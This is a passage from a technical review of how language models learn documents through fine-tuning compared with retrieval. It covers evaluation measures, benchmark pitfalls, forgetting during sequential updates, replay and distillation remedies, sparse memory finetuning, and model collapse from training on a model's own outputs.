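A closed-book score is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how difficult the questions are and how well the model could answer them with the text in its prompt. Two more scores on the same questions put it in context: the untrained model's closed-book score $b$ and its open-book score $o$. If the trained model scores $c$ closed-book, training has closed this share of the gap:

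$$\frac{c-b}{o-b}$$

Applied to experiments by Caccia, by Jiang and by Tang and colleagues, the formula gives:

| Questions about | Untrained | Trained | Text in the prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 39.0% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Films, Llama-2 7B | 9.5% | 48.1% | 72.2% | 62% |
| Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% | Nearly 100% |

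The film model scored nine points higher than the story model, but training had closed the same share of the gap for both. The measure becomes unreliable when $o$ is close to $b$, because a few lucky answers can then change it a lot. All three scores should be measured with the same prompt. If the trained model may reason before it answers, the untrained one should be allowed to as well.

### Questions, samples and chance

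Test questions should come from the source text and not from the training pairs, or the score will hide whatever the generator missed.

A test written by a second model can still overlap with the training questions. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) cut Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024 into chunks of 200 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote two multiple-choice questions about each chunk for training, and GPT-4 wrote two for the test. Because the chunks are so short, some test questions are probably near copies of training questions. Training raised the accuracy of three models with 7 billion weights from 28–33% to 81–88%. Part of that rise must also come from practice with the format, since the trained models had an extra output layer that only picked one of the four options.

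Chance affects a score in two ways. First, the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Han and colleagues reduce this variation by having the model answer each question eight times and averaging the results. Second, the score depends on which questions are in the test, and repeating them doesn't change that. Han and colleagues use 150 questions from FinanceBench, so a lead of three points means four or five more correct answers.

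Repeated answers allow another measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A fact that the model produces 10% of the time has a pass@8 of 57%, so the measure can reveal facts that the model has stored but rarely retrieves. It is useless for yes-or-no questions, where guessing reaches 99.6% in eight attempts.

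### Invented documents

A test of learning also needs texts that the model has not already seen. A company's private manual usually meets this condition, but a public benchmark may not, and researchers therefore invent documents. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, had GPT-4o do this in five steps:

1. It outlines an invented event, using some unusual words and a year from the prompt to keep the events different.
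2. It expands the outline into a fact sheet with people, places and other details.
3. It writes documents from the fact sheet in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post.
4. It writes questions and answers about each document.
5. It answers every question twice, once without the document and once with it.

The test uses only questions that GPT-4o got wrong without the document. An operator can filter questions about a manual the same way, although a model that failed once may still guess some of the remaining questions correctly later.

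Kirchenbauer and colleagues then trained Llama and Gemma models on the documents, without the questions. To test for memorised wording, they gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test for learned facts, they used multiple-choice questions. The two results differed most clearly for the fact sheets, which were bare lists. A model trained on these soon predicted them almost perfectly, but improved less on the questions than models trained on the documents in several styles. When invented text made up 5% of the training data and ordinary web text the rest, the models went through a period of getting better at predicting documents they had not trained on. At 50% or more, they apparently memorised the wording without first going through this period.

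The most useful part of the design is a control. The researchers left a third of the events out of training altogether and asked about those as well. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model's score rose almost as much on the second group of events, which it had read nothing about. Without this control, the 13.4-point gain would have looked like learned facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mostly picked up general patterns in the invented documents, and they suspect that the events overlap more than intended. The experiment used no QA pairs, so it doesn't show that training on them would fail in the same way.

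Some of the improvement came from badly made answer options. GPT-4o had written the questions without options, and the researchers added wrong answers afterwards. "Western and Eastern" became an option in nearly a third of the questions, including one that asks who discovered something. Of the questions about left-out events that the model newly got right, it had first chosen "Western and Eastern" in 30%, so it had at least learned to reject an implausible answer. Other questions had two defensible options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity". The duplicate filter also compared only the questions, so two differently worded ones with the answer "Lake Ypsilon" both stayed in.

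An operator can easily copy this control by leaving a few chapters of a manual out of the training data and including questions about them in the test. If the score on those chapters rises as much as the score on the others, the model has learned how to take the test rather than what the manual contains.

### Questions that join several documents

People want a trained model to recall facts and to use several of them together, which is harder. The best-known result on using facts together comes from the SPA study, where training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MultiHop-RAG from 60.91% to 86.64% with no articles in the prompt. The starting score is high for a model that should have known little about the news in the questions.

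How the benchmark was built explains much of this. For *MultiHop-RAG*, Tang and Yang (2024) collected 609 news articles from the last months of 2023. GPT-4 linked two to four statements that shared a person, company or topic, and wrote a question that required all of them to answer.

| Kind of question | Share of the benchmark | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 33.5% | Yes or no |
| Inference | 31.9% | The name that the statements share |
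| Order in time | 22.8% | Yes, no, before or after |
| Unanswerable | 11.8% | Insufficient information |

More than half of the questions have only two likely answers, so guessing between them at random would earn about 28 points. Many inference questions can also be guessed. One asks which platform is at the centre of articles about AI voice copying, "reaction" videos and young people's use of apps at night, and a reader could guess YouTube without seeing the articles. Both models in the SPA study are newer than the benchmark, so they may also have seen some of the articles in pretraining.

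In Tang and Yang's tests, GPT-4 scored 56% with retrieved passages and 89% when they gave it the right ones. It is odd that an untrained 7-billion-weight model given no text scored higher in the other study than GPT-4 did with retrieval. The two studies used different prompts and rules for reading the answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but this result is a reason to distrust the absolute numbers.

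How much of the 26-point gain survives? On a favourable reading, the untrained model was guessing throughout, and the trained model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest equally well:

$$k + (1-k)\times 0.609 = 0.866$$

This gives $k \approx 66\%$, which would be an impressive amount of knowledge to combine from memory. But the model may also have become better at guessing, for example by learning which answer is more common. Guessing alone probably can't explain a gain this large, but the size of the real effect is unknown without scores for each kind of question and a control with left-out articles.

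The results of Yang, Song and colleagues do not settle the question. They describe their questions as multi-hop, but GPT-4 wrote each one from a single 200-token chunk, so the facts to be joined were a sentence or two apart. A model trained on that chunk may never have to connect separate documents.

Results on other kinds of reasoning are uneven. Han and colleagues' trained models do fairly well on questions about a whole story or a patient's history, scoring between 68% and 77%. There is least evidence about calculation. Tang and colleagues say they have not tested intensive numerical reasoning or fast-changing knowledge, and an overall score on FinanceBench does not separate finding a figure from calculating with one. Small caches did badly on company reports with tables, so an operator whose users need calculations should put the figures in the prompt.

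### Reasoning aloud as an aid to recall

Writing out reasoning first helps a model recall stored facts, and Calderon and colleagues found that it helps most where direct recall is weakest. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Almost all of their questions asked for a single fact.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, whatever words the model generates. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% with real reasoning. Accuracy increased with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to fall.

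The content of the reasoning also helps, particularly when the measure is whether any of many attempts is right. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and got the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit, so the related facts do seem to help the model recall the answer.

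The model can also invent the related facts. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, 41.4% of final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions exaggerate this difference because they produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers checked the facts with a model that could search the web, and an operator who has to search the source text to check the reasoning might as well put the passages in the prompt.

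Models can also learn to recall better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first confirmed that reasoning helps recall. GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to other trivia questions, and the score rose to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, which the training did not include, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. The reasoning did not look much better to a human reader, and often the model just named the right answer sooner.

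The smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion weights, gained little from reasoning, going from 11.8% to 12.7% on TriviaQA. All of this work also concerns facts from pretraining, and a model may know fewer facts related to one it learned recently from generated pairs. For the ferry notice, the model could recall the silt by first recalling Skell and its harbour, but only if the training text connected them. This is another reason to use pairs with explained answers, which give the model practice in writing such connections before it answers.

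### Training against retrieval

For several years, retrieval clearly worked better than training. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 910 multiple-choice questions, written with GPT-4, about American events too recent for the models to know. Mistral 7B scored 48.1% without retrieval or further training, and 87.5% with retrieval. Training on the articles raised its score only to 50.4%, and adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. The trained model with retrieval scored 83.0%, below retrieval alone, so the training had impaired the model in some way. The questions favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each of them from one passage. The training text was also meagre by current standards, with no question-answer pairs and very little rewriting.

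Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with hundreds of times more generated text than source text, half of it question-answer pairs and half documents. They used a Llama model and a Qwen3 model, each with 8 billion weights.

| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (stories) | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY (stories) | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
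| LongHealth (patient records) | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth (patient records) | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six settings, and by about a point and a half on average over all six. Several of the differences are too small to mean much. With Llama, training led by five questions out of 400 on the patient records, and with Qwen3, it lost by five out of 150 on the company filings. The results support the conclusion that training now does about as well as retrieval.

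The last column is more convincing. Training and retrieval together beat retrieval alone every time, by 5.9 points on average and by 10.3 points for Llama on the patient records. This reverses what Ovadia and colleagues found. The retriever may supply details the model has not stored, while training supplies background that makes the passages easier to understand. The model was also trained to explain its answers, which could help it read any passage, so some of the gain may not depend on the documents it was trained on.

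The retrieval system was good. A model with 8 billion weights found the 128 most relevant chunks, and a reranker of the same size compared each chunk with the question and kept the best eight. The system searched only once per question. One that reads the first results and searches again might do better on questions that need several passages, but the comparison didn't include one.

The small size of the answering models limits the claim more seriously. Han and colleagues write that small models have the most to gain from new ways of learning. A larger model may also make much better use of retrieved text. When Tang and Yang put the right evidence in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 89% and Llama-2 with 70 billion weights scored 32%. Training also had outside help, because a larger model wrote most of the training text. The results therefore give little evidence on whether someone with access to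 a frontier model should train a small one instead of giving the large one a search tool.

### Criteria for choosing

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the conventional advice, which is to use retrieval for knowledge that changes often, answers that need sources and large private collections, and to use fine-tuning for style, new reasoning skills and fast responses. Han and colleagues' results show that training can now supply knowledge too, so the choice depends more on practical matters.

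The simplest factor is how often the text changes. When a price list changes, a retrieval system needs only one new passage, while a trained model needs new question-answer pairs and more training. Until it is retrained, the model will give the old price as if it were current. Documents that change every week therefore belong in a retrieval index, but a finished novel or the manual for a discontinued machine can go into the weights.

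The number of questions decides whether training pays for itself. A rough calculation is possible for the 500,000-token manual and a model with 8 billion weights. By Han and colleagues' estimates, training that matches retrieval takes about 27 trillion operations per source token, or $1.3\times10^{19}$ in total. Retrieval needs no such training but costs more at every question. If the chunks are 500 tokens long, the reranker reads 64,000 tokens and the answering model 4,000. At two operations per weight and token, that is

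$$2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 68{,}000 \approx 1.1\times10^{15}$$

operations per question. Training breaks even after about 12,000 questions. The help desk with 100,000 questions a month would get there in four days, and the lawyer with thirty a month in 34 years. Nearly all of the retrieval cost is the reranker. Without it, the break-even point moves to about 210,000 questions, or two months for the help desk. The real figures are higher in both cases, because the estimate leaves out the text that the generator has to read. Every major revision of the manual also starts the count again.

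Speed can matter more than total compute. *RING* (2026) lists delay and engineering effort among the drawbacks of retrieval. Each user waits for the search before the answer begins, and someone has to build and maintain the index.

Retrieval also has a clear advantage when readers must be able to check an answer. A trained model can cite a source from memory, but the citation may be wrong, like any other recalled fact, so the operator would need a search to verify it.

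Removing a passage from an index takes it out of every later answer, but single facts are difficult to remove from a model's weights, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues note. A model that no longer recites a document may still answer questions about it in other words, so anyone checking a deletion has to ask questions as well as test for recitation. If a customer could demand that a company erase their records, the company should keep the records out of the weights or train a separate adapter or cache for each customer, which it can delete as a file. It would also have to delete the question-answer pairs generated from the records.

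Many operators will want both, with the stable material in the weights and an index for details and recent changes. Letting the model decide when to search is risky, because a model with partial knowledge often gives a confident wrong answer without recognising that it needs to look anything up (*From Memorization to Absorption*, 2026). Training on a manual creates this kind of partial knowledge, so it is safer to search for every question about the manual, as Han and colleagues did.

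## Adding further documents without losing earlier knowledge

Suppose a model has learned the ferry notice, and an operator then trains it on a second invented notice, about the Tarn Head Railway. In the notice, Joss Arkell founded the railway, and it closed after a landslide. The new training can do three kinds of damage. The model may stop naming Marta Velling as the founder of the ferry line. It may get worse at unrelated skills, such as arithmetic or following instructions. Or it may give the new facts as answers to questions about other things, for example by blaming a landslide when asked why a real railway closed.

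The damage happens because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. In a very simple model, a weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into the output $Wx$. A training step on a new fact with input $x_{\text{new}}$ changes the matrix to $W + \eta\, e\, x_{\text{new}}^{\top}$, where $e$ is the error to correct and $\eta$ is the step size. For an old fact with input $x_{\text{old}}$, the output then shifts by

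$$\eta\, e\,(x_{\text{new}}\cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

The dot product measures how much the two inputs have in common. If it is zero, the old answer does not change. A question about the founder of a ferry line has a lot in common with one about the founder of a railway, so training on one also changes the answer to the other.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It did not make these mistakes when the invented place was called Loc_fcfb42 instead, even after learning many new facts.

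### Twenty facts in a row

In an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the damage built up quickly. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, training a new rank-16 LoRA adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

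They compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements gave the model the same sentence over and over in two formats. Varied examples gave it 24 different items per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a described situation and contrasts with what people normally believe. The test used new questions of five types, illustrated here in shortened form:

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
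|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change with temperature? | It melts below −10 °C. |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts. |
| Application | How would you make it liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C. |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it. |
| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? | It melts. |

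Strict scoring requires the exact conclusion the question asks for. Lenient scoring also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without answering the question. On the liquid nitrogen question, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes lenient scoring but fails strict scoring. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

Right after training on a single fact, the gap was 26–28 points with repeated statements and 3–4 points with varied examples. Training eight times longer on the repeated statements did not help the model use the fact. Training on 24 different recall and rewording prompts cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though none of them applied the fact. Varied wording seems to provide most of the benefit, and examples that apply the fact may add little.

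After the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues went back to the first nineteen. They scored these strictly and left out the counterfactual questions.

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers, forward KL | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers, reverse KL | 31% |
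| Varied examples | 46% |

Forward KL weights the differences between teacher and student by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. On a second set of invented facts, the results were 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples.

Distillation did worse than ordinary training on the varied examples, which is surprising because it did better in the experiments of Kujanpää and colleagues. This is possibly because Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the answers in the varied examples, while the distilled models learned from answers by Qwen3-4B. The teacher was also the model as it stood before each new fact, so earlier updates had already damaged it. Comparing the distillation variants with each other is more informative. Training on the student's own answers at least doubled what the model retained.

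### Later training decides what survives

Teaching a model a document especially well the first time might keep it from forgetting that document later. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by teaching a model one fact and then ten others, with either kind of data at each stage. They did this for 24 different first facts. The table shows the strict score on the first fact after the model had been taught the other ten.

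| First fact taught with | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised the score by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the first fact lowered it by 2.4 points, which is within the range of chance. Whether a model remembers the first nine documents after training on a tenth therefore depends mostly on how varied the examples for the tenth are, and an operator can't ensure it in advance.

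Part of the effect may come from the size of the updates. Twenty-four steps on one sentence push the weights in much the same direction, so they move the weights further than 24 steps on different examples. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, and smaller steps might give some of the same protection.

To keep the updates from interfering with each other, an extra loss term pushed each new adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. This more than halved the overlap between adapters, but the score on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the term and 44.4% without it. The overlap was under 1% to begin with, so there was little to remove.

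Varied examples did not protect general ability either. On 100 questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on twenty facts, a big loss for so little new knowledge. An ordinary manual should do less harm per fact, since it mostly adds to what a model knows instead of contradicting it, but it contains far more than twenty facts.

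### Forgotten facts are not necessarily erased

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. Among facts taught by repeated statements, the final model failed every question in 54 cases. In these cases, a median of 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. For example, if learning a fact had raised the log-probability from −40 to −10, it would later have fallen only to about −19.

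Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 68.8% contained material from a fact taught later. The model seems to have kept a trace of the old facts rather than erasing them, but answered with newer ones.

This evidence is indirect. The facts were all odd statements in a similar style, so later training could have made an old statement more probable simply by making that style more probable. Measuring the log-probability of invented facts that the model had never been taught would show how much of the 69% comes from this effect. O'Neill and colleagues also did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers. Still, an operator who has to delete a customer's records should not count on later training to overwrite them.

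### Invented answers after learning new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to facts a model knew before fine-tuning. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

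The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, and the relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

$k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

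The harm was worst when all the training facts were unknown and training went on for 50 passes. Accuracy on test facts that the original model had always answered correctly fell to 55.8%. When training stopped at the point where the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes, accuracy on the same facts was 95.6%.

Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping early or removing the unknown facts. These are sensible ways to teach a model a style or a task, but they don't help someone who wants to teach it a manual, because early stopping worked by ending the training before the model had learned most of the new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several later methods that match the training data to what the model already knows, and they have the same drawback. It also mentions teaching the facts through continued pretraining before any fine-tuning,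 which suits a manual better.

The 2024 experiment may overstate the risk of losing earlier knowledge when the question-answer pairs are well prepared. It used one short answer per fact, repeated up to 50 times, which is similar to O'Neill and colleagues' repeated statements.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, examined which new facts make a model less accurate about what it already knows. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them in advance. In the fine-tuning data, they then replaced all the facts of one kind, such as every subject of study, with facts about people the model had never seen. The model's accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the people it already knew. Its accuracy on real-world questions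 from Wikidata also fell.

The number of new facts mattered less than whether any familiar facts of the same kind remained. Even a few new facts did severe harm when no familiar ones remained, whereas accuracy otherwise declined slowly until the new facts were in the majority. Dang and colleagues traced this harm to attention. After training on unfamiliar people, the model attended less to the name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words, so it treated similarly worded questions alike. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and improved accuracy.

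Dang and colleagues conclude that the errors spread through similar wording, not similar meaning, but both may matter. In the Bergadena experiment, a name that resembles a city's did harm and a meaningless code did not. The two results may not conflict, because Dang and colleagues varied the wording around the name, whereas the Bergadena experiment varied the name itself.

### How far one surprising sentence spreads

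Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how learning a single text affects a model's answers on unrelated subjects in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Gemini to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords, and trained models on one text at a time. In one text, people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin.

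They measured the spread by how much more probable the keyword $w$ became after unrelated prompts $c$ on the same theme:

$$S = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \frac{p_{\text{after}}(w\mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(w\mid c)}$$

The models produced the keywords more often as the scores rose. But a high score does not always mean frequent errors, because a word can become a hundred times more probable and still be rare.

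The best predictor of the spread was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread to contexts where they didn't belong, while more probable ones mostly didn't. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, in both continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Three exposures to a text were enough for the pattern to appear, but it was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt. Sun and colleagues don't know the mechanism.

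One of their two remedies is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. In the ferry notice, "It closed because silt" follows a sentence about how busy the line was, so a model would probably assign "silt" a low probability there. A less surprising version might be: "The harbour at Skell grew too shallow for ships as fine mud settled on the bottom. This silt forced the line to close." On the 48 texts that had spread most, such rewriting reduced the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the texts. Pairs with explained answers lead up to the keyword in a similar way, so they may already provide some of this benefit.

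The other remedy changes the training step by discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes. This reduced the spread by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, with little loss in memorisation and no loss in predicting Wikipedia text. Sun and colleagues found it by accident while testing the usual practice of keeping only the largest changes.

### Replay

*Replay* means mixing general training text into the new data. Han and colleagues used 10% web text in all of their runs. They did not test other amounts and left the study of forgetting to later work, so 10% is a reasonable default but may not be the best amount. They cite Kotha and Liang's *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) in support of replay. The best measurement for documents trained into a model is still from Kujanpää and colleagues, who used general requests for half of each batch and recovered most of the drop in score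 on a hard exam.

Web text can't refresh a model's knowledge of the Orrin Sound Line, however. To preserve knowledge of earlier documents, an operator has to replay pairs about them, which takes more training as the collection grows. Suppose each document needs one unit of training. Retraining on everything each time a document arrives takes $1+2+\dots+10=55$ units for ten documents and 5,050 for a hundred. If old pairs instead make up a fixed 20% of each update, ten documents take about 12.5 units and a hundred about 125. But the old pairs are then spread over more documents, so each earlier document gets about 3% of its original training in the tenth update and about 0.25% in the hundredth.

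Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) make this objection to replay in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, although they accept that replay works. They add that it is hard to know which earlier data to replay because modern models go through several stages of training.

### Keeping the old predictions

Distillation can protect old knowledge without retraining the model on all of it, because it keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* compares three approaches. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model new facts but made it forget old ones. Freezing some of the weights preserved the old facts but prevented the model from learning new ones. With self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own earlier predictions, it learned the new facts and kept the old ones.

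The gains O'Neill and colleagues found from training on the student's own answers also support this. But the best distilled model still lost over two thirds of the earlier facts, so distillation alone is not enough for a long series of updates.

### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues instead limit which weights an update can change. They use a model in which one layer is a memory of a million slots, each holding a vector. For every token the model looks up the 32 best-matching slots in each of four parallel searches. Some slots are useful for almost any text, for instance because they help with grammar, and changing those would do widespread damage. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses a lot and ordinary text uses rarely. It gives slot $i$ the score

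$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary web text used for comparison, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that read it. Search engines use the same formula to find the words that are typical of a document.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads and there are 1,000 comparison batches. A grammar slot that is read 40 times in the batch and appears in 990 of the comparison batches scores 0.00004. A slot that is read only 20 times but appears in just three comparison batches scores 0.011, about 275 times as much. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 for a single fact and 10,000 for a paragraph.

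The researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and measured F1 on Natural Questions, which was not part of the training. F1 dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with a LoRA adapter and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. In a second test, they trained the model on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence, each in several versions written with *Active Reading*. All three methods then did equally well on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting of everything else.

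These percentages are relative to a low starting score, since a model this small scores only about 0.14 on Natural Questions. Each method used the optimiser that suited it best. With the sparse method's optimiser, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less but also learned less, so the choice of optimiser doesn't account for the sparse method's advantage.

A more practical obstacle is that few existing models have such a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models. It reports that the resulting model forgot little when learning trivia facts, while a fully fine-tuned model learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

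### Google's sleep framework

Another way to avoid overwriting earlier knowledge is to add weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model alternate between taking in new material and a "sleep" phase in which it trains on text it has generated. Google Research described the idea for a wider audience in *The sleep framework* (October 2026).

Some of the model's layers change often and others rarely. Before a fast-changing layer takes its next update, the system adds a small set of new weights to a slower layer. It trains only these weights, until the model with both the update and the new weights gives the same answers as the model without the update. The new weights thus preserve what the update would have removed. In the following "dreaming" stage, the model writes training texts about the recent material and learns to write more of the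 kind that help, much as in SEAL.

On SQuAD questions asked without the passage, the full system scored 48.9% for single passages and 46.2% for 200 passages together. Behrouz and colleagues give SEAL's scores as 46.7% and 43.2%. The lead is small, and SEAL reached 55.6% on single passages with a better prompt. Without dreaming, the system scored 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the gain came from the generated texts. The SQuAD test measures only how well the model learns new passages, not whether it keeps earlier knowledge.

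In a more informative test of forgetting, the model learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three stages of consolidation, it did nearly as well on both as when it had learned each language separately. With ordinary fine-tuning or a trained KV cache, it forgot at least one of them. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two languages, and the method requires architectural changes that an operator can't simply make to an existing model.

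### Adding a tenth document

With an ordinary model, the safest option is to go back to the original weights and train on the pairs from all ten documents together. For ten manuals of 500,000 tokens, at the six and a half hours each estimated earlier, this would take about 65 hours on eight H100s. Separate adapters or caches are another good option if most questions concern only one document. If the operator has to update the existing model, the evidence supports a schedule like this:

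1. Save a copy of the current weights. Test the model on questions about each of the nine documents, on a general exam, and on unrelated questions that resemble those about the new document.
2. Generate varied pairs with explained answers from the tenth document. Use the original model or a separate generator, so that errors from earlier updates don't get into the new pairs.
3. Mix about 70% new material with 20% pairs from the nine older documents and 10% general text. The 10% follows Han and colleagues. The 20% is only a starting point, and it should include familiar facts of the same kinds as the new ones.
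4. Train by distillation if possible, with the original model as the teacher and the relevant passage in its prompt. Keep the learning rate low, and make sure that older pairs are still in the mix at the end.
5. Repeat all the tests. Look through the wrong answers for names and numbers from the tenth document, which would show that its facts are spreading.
6. If the older scores have dropped too far, return to the saved weights and try again with more old pairs or smaller steps. After several updates, retrain from the original weights on everything.

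## How training on a model's own outputs drifts and collapses

An operator who keeps updating a model may let each version write the training text for the next. If a version is no longer given the source text, it can write only what its weights contain, and its omissions and mistakes pass into the next version. This gradual departure from the source text or the original data is called *drift*. Over many rounds, drift can lead to *model collapse*, a loss of information that starts with rare content.

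### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose a model writes about old ferries, and one in every thousand of its sentences mentions the *Grey Petrel*. It writes 1,000 sentences, and the next version trains on nothing else. The chance that none of them mentions the ship is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

If the ship doesn't turn up in one round, the next version never learns its name, so neither that version nor any later one can write about it. If the ship does turn up, the number of mentions varies by chance from round to round and can recover even after falling to one.

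The table shows the probability that a fact has disappeared if each round produces 1,000 sentences and each version of the model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Under these conditions, chance is the only cause of loss.

| Rounds | Fact in 1 of 1,000 sentences | Fact in 1 of 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 63% | 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

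More text slows the loss. With 10,000 sentences a round, the *Grey Petrel* would start with about ten mentions and follow the right-hand column.

A gene variant can vanish from a small population by chance alone, a process population geneticists call neutral drift. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested whether the same process occurs in language models trained on their own outputs. Le trained a very simple model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it, on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each later version on the previous version's output. After twelve rounds, the training text contained only 20% as many different rare words as at the start. A calculation based only on word frequencies and chance gave the same 20%.

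When 10% of each round's text came fresh from the book, 49% of the rare words remained, even though that 10% contained only 15% of them. More remained because copying from one round to the next preserves some of the rare words that earlier fresh text brought back.

### How the spread shrinks

The same thing happens to numbers. Suppose ferry crossing times follow a bell curve. A model estimates the mean and variance from $n$ crossing times and generates $n$ new times from its estimate, and the next model sees only those. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the estimated variance in round $t$, then

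$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\sigma_t^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

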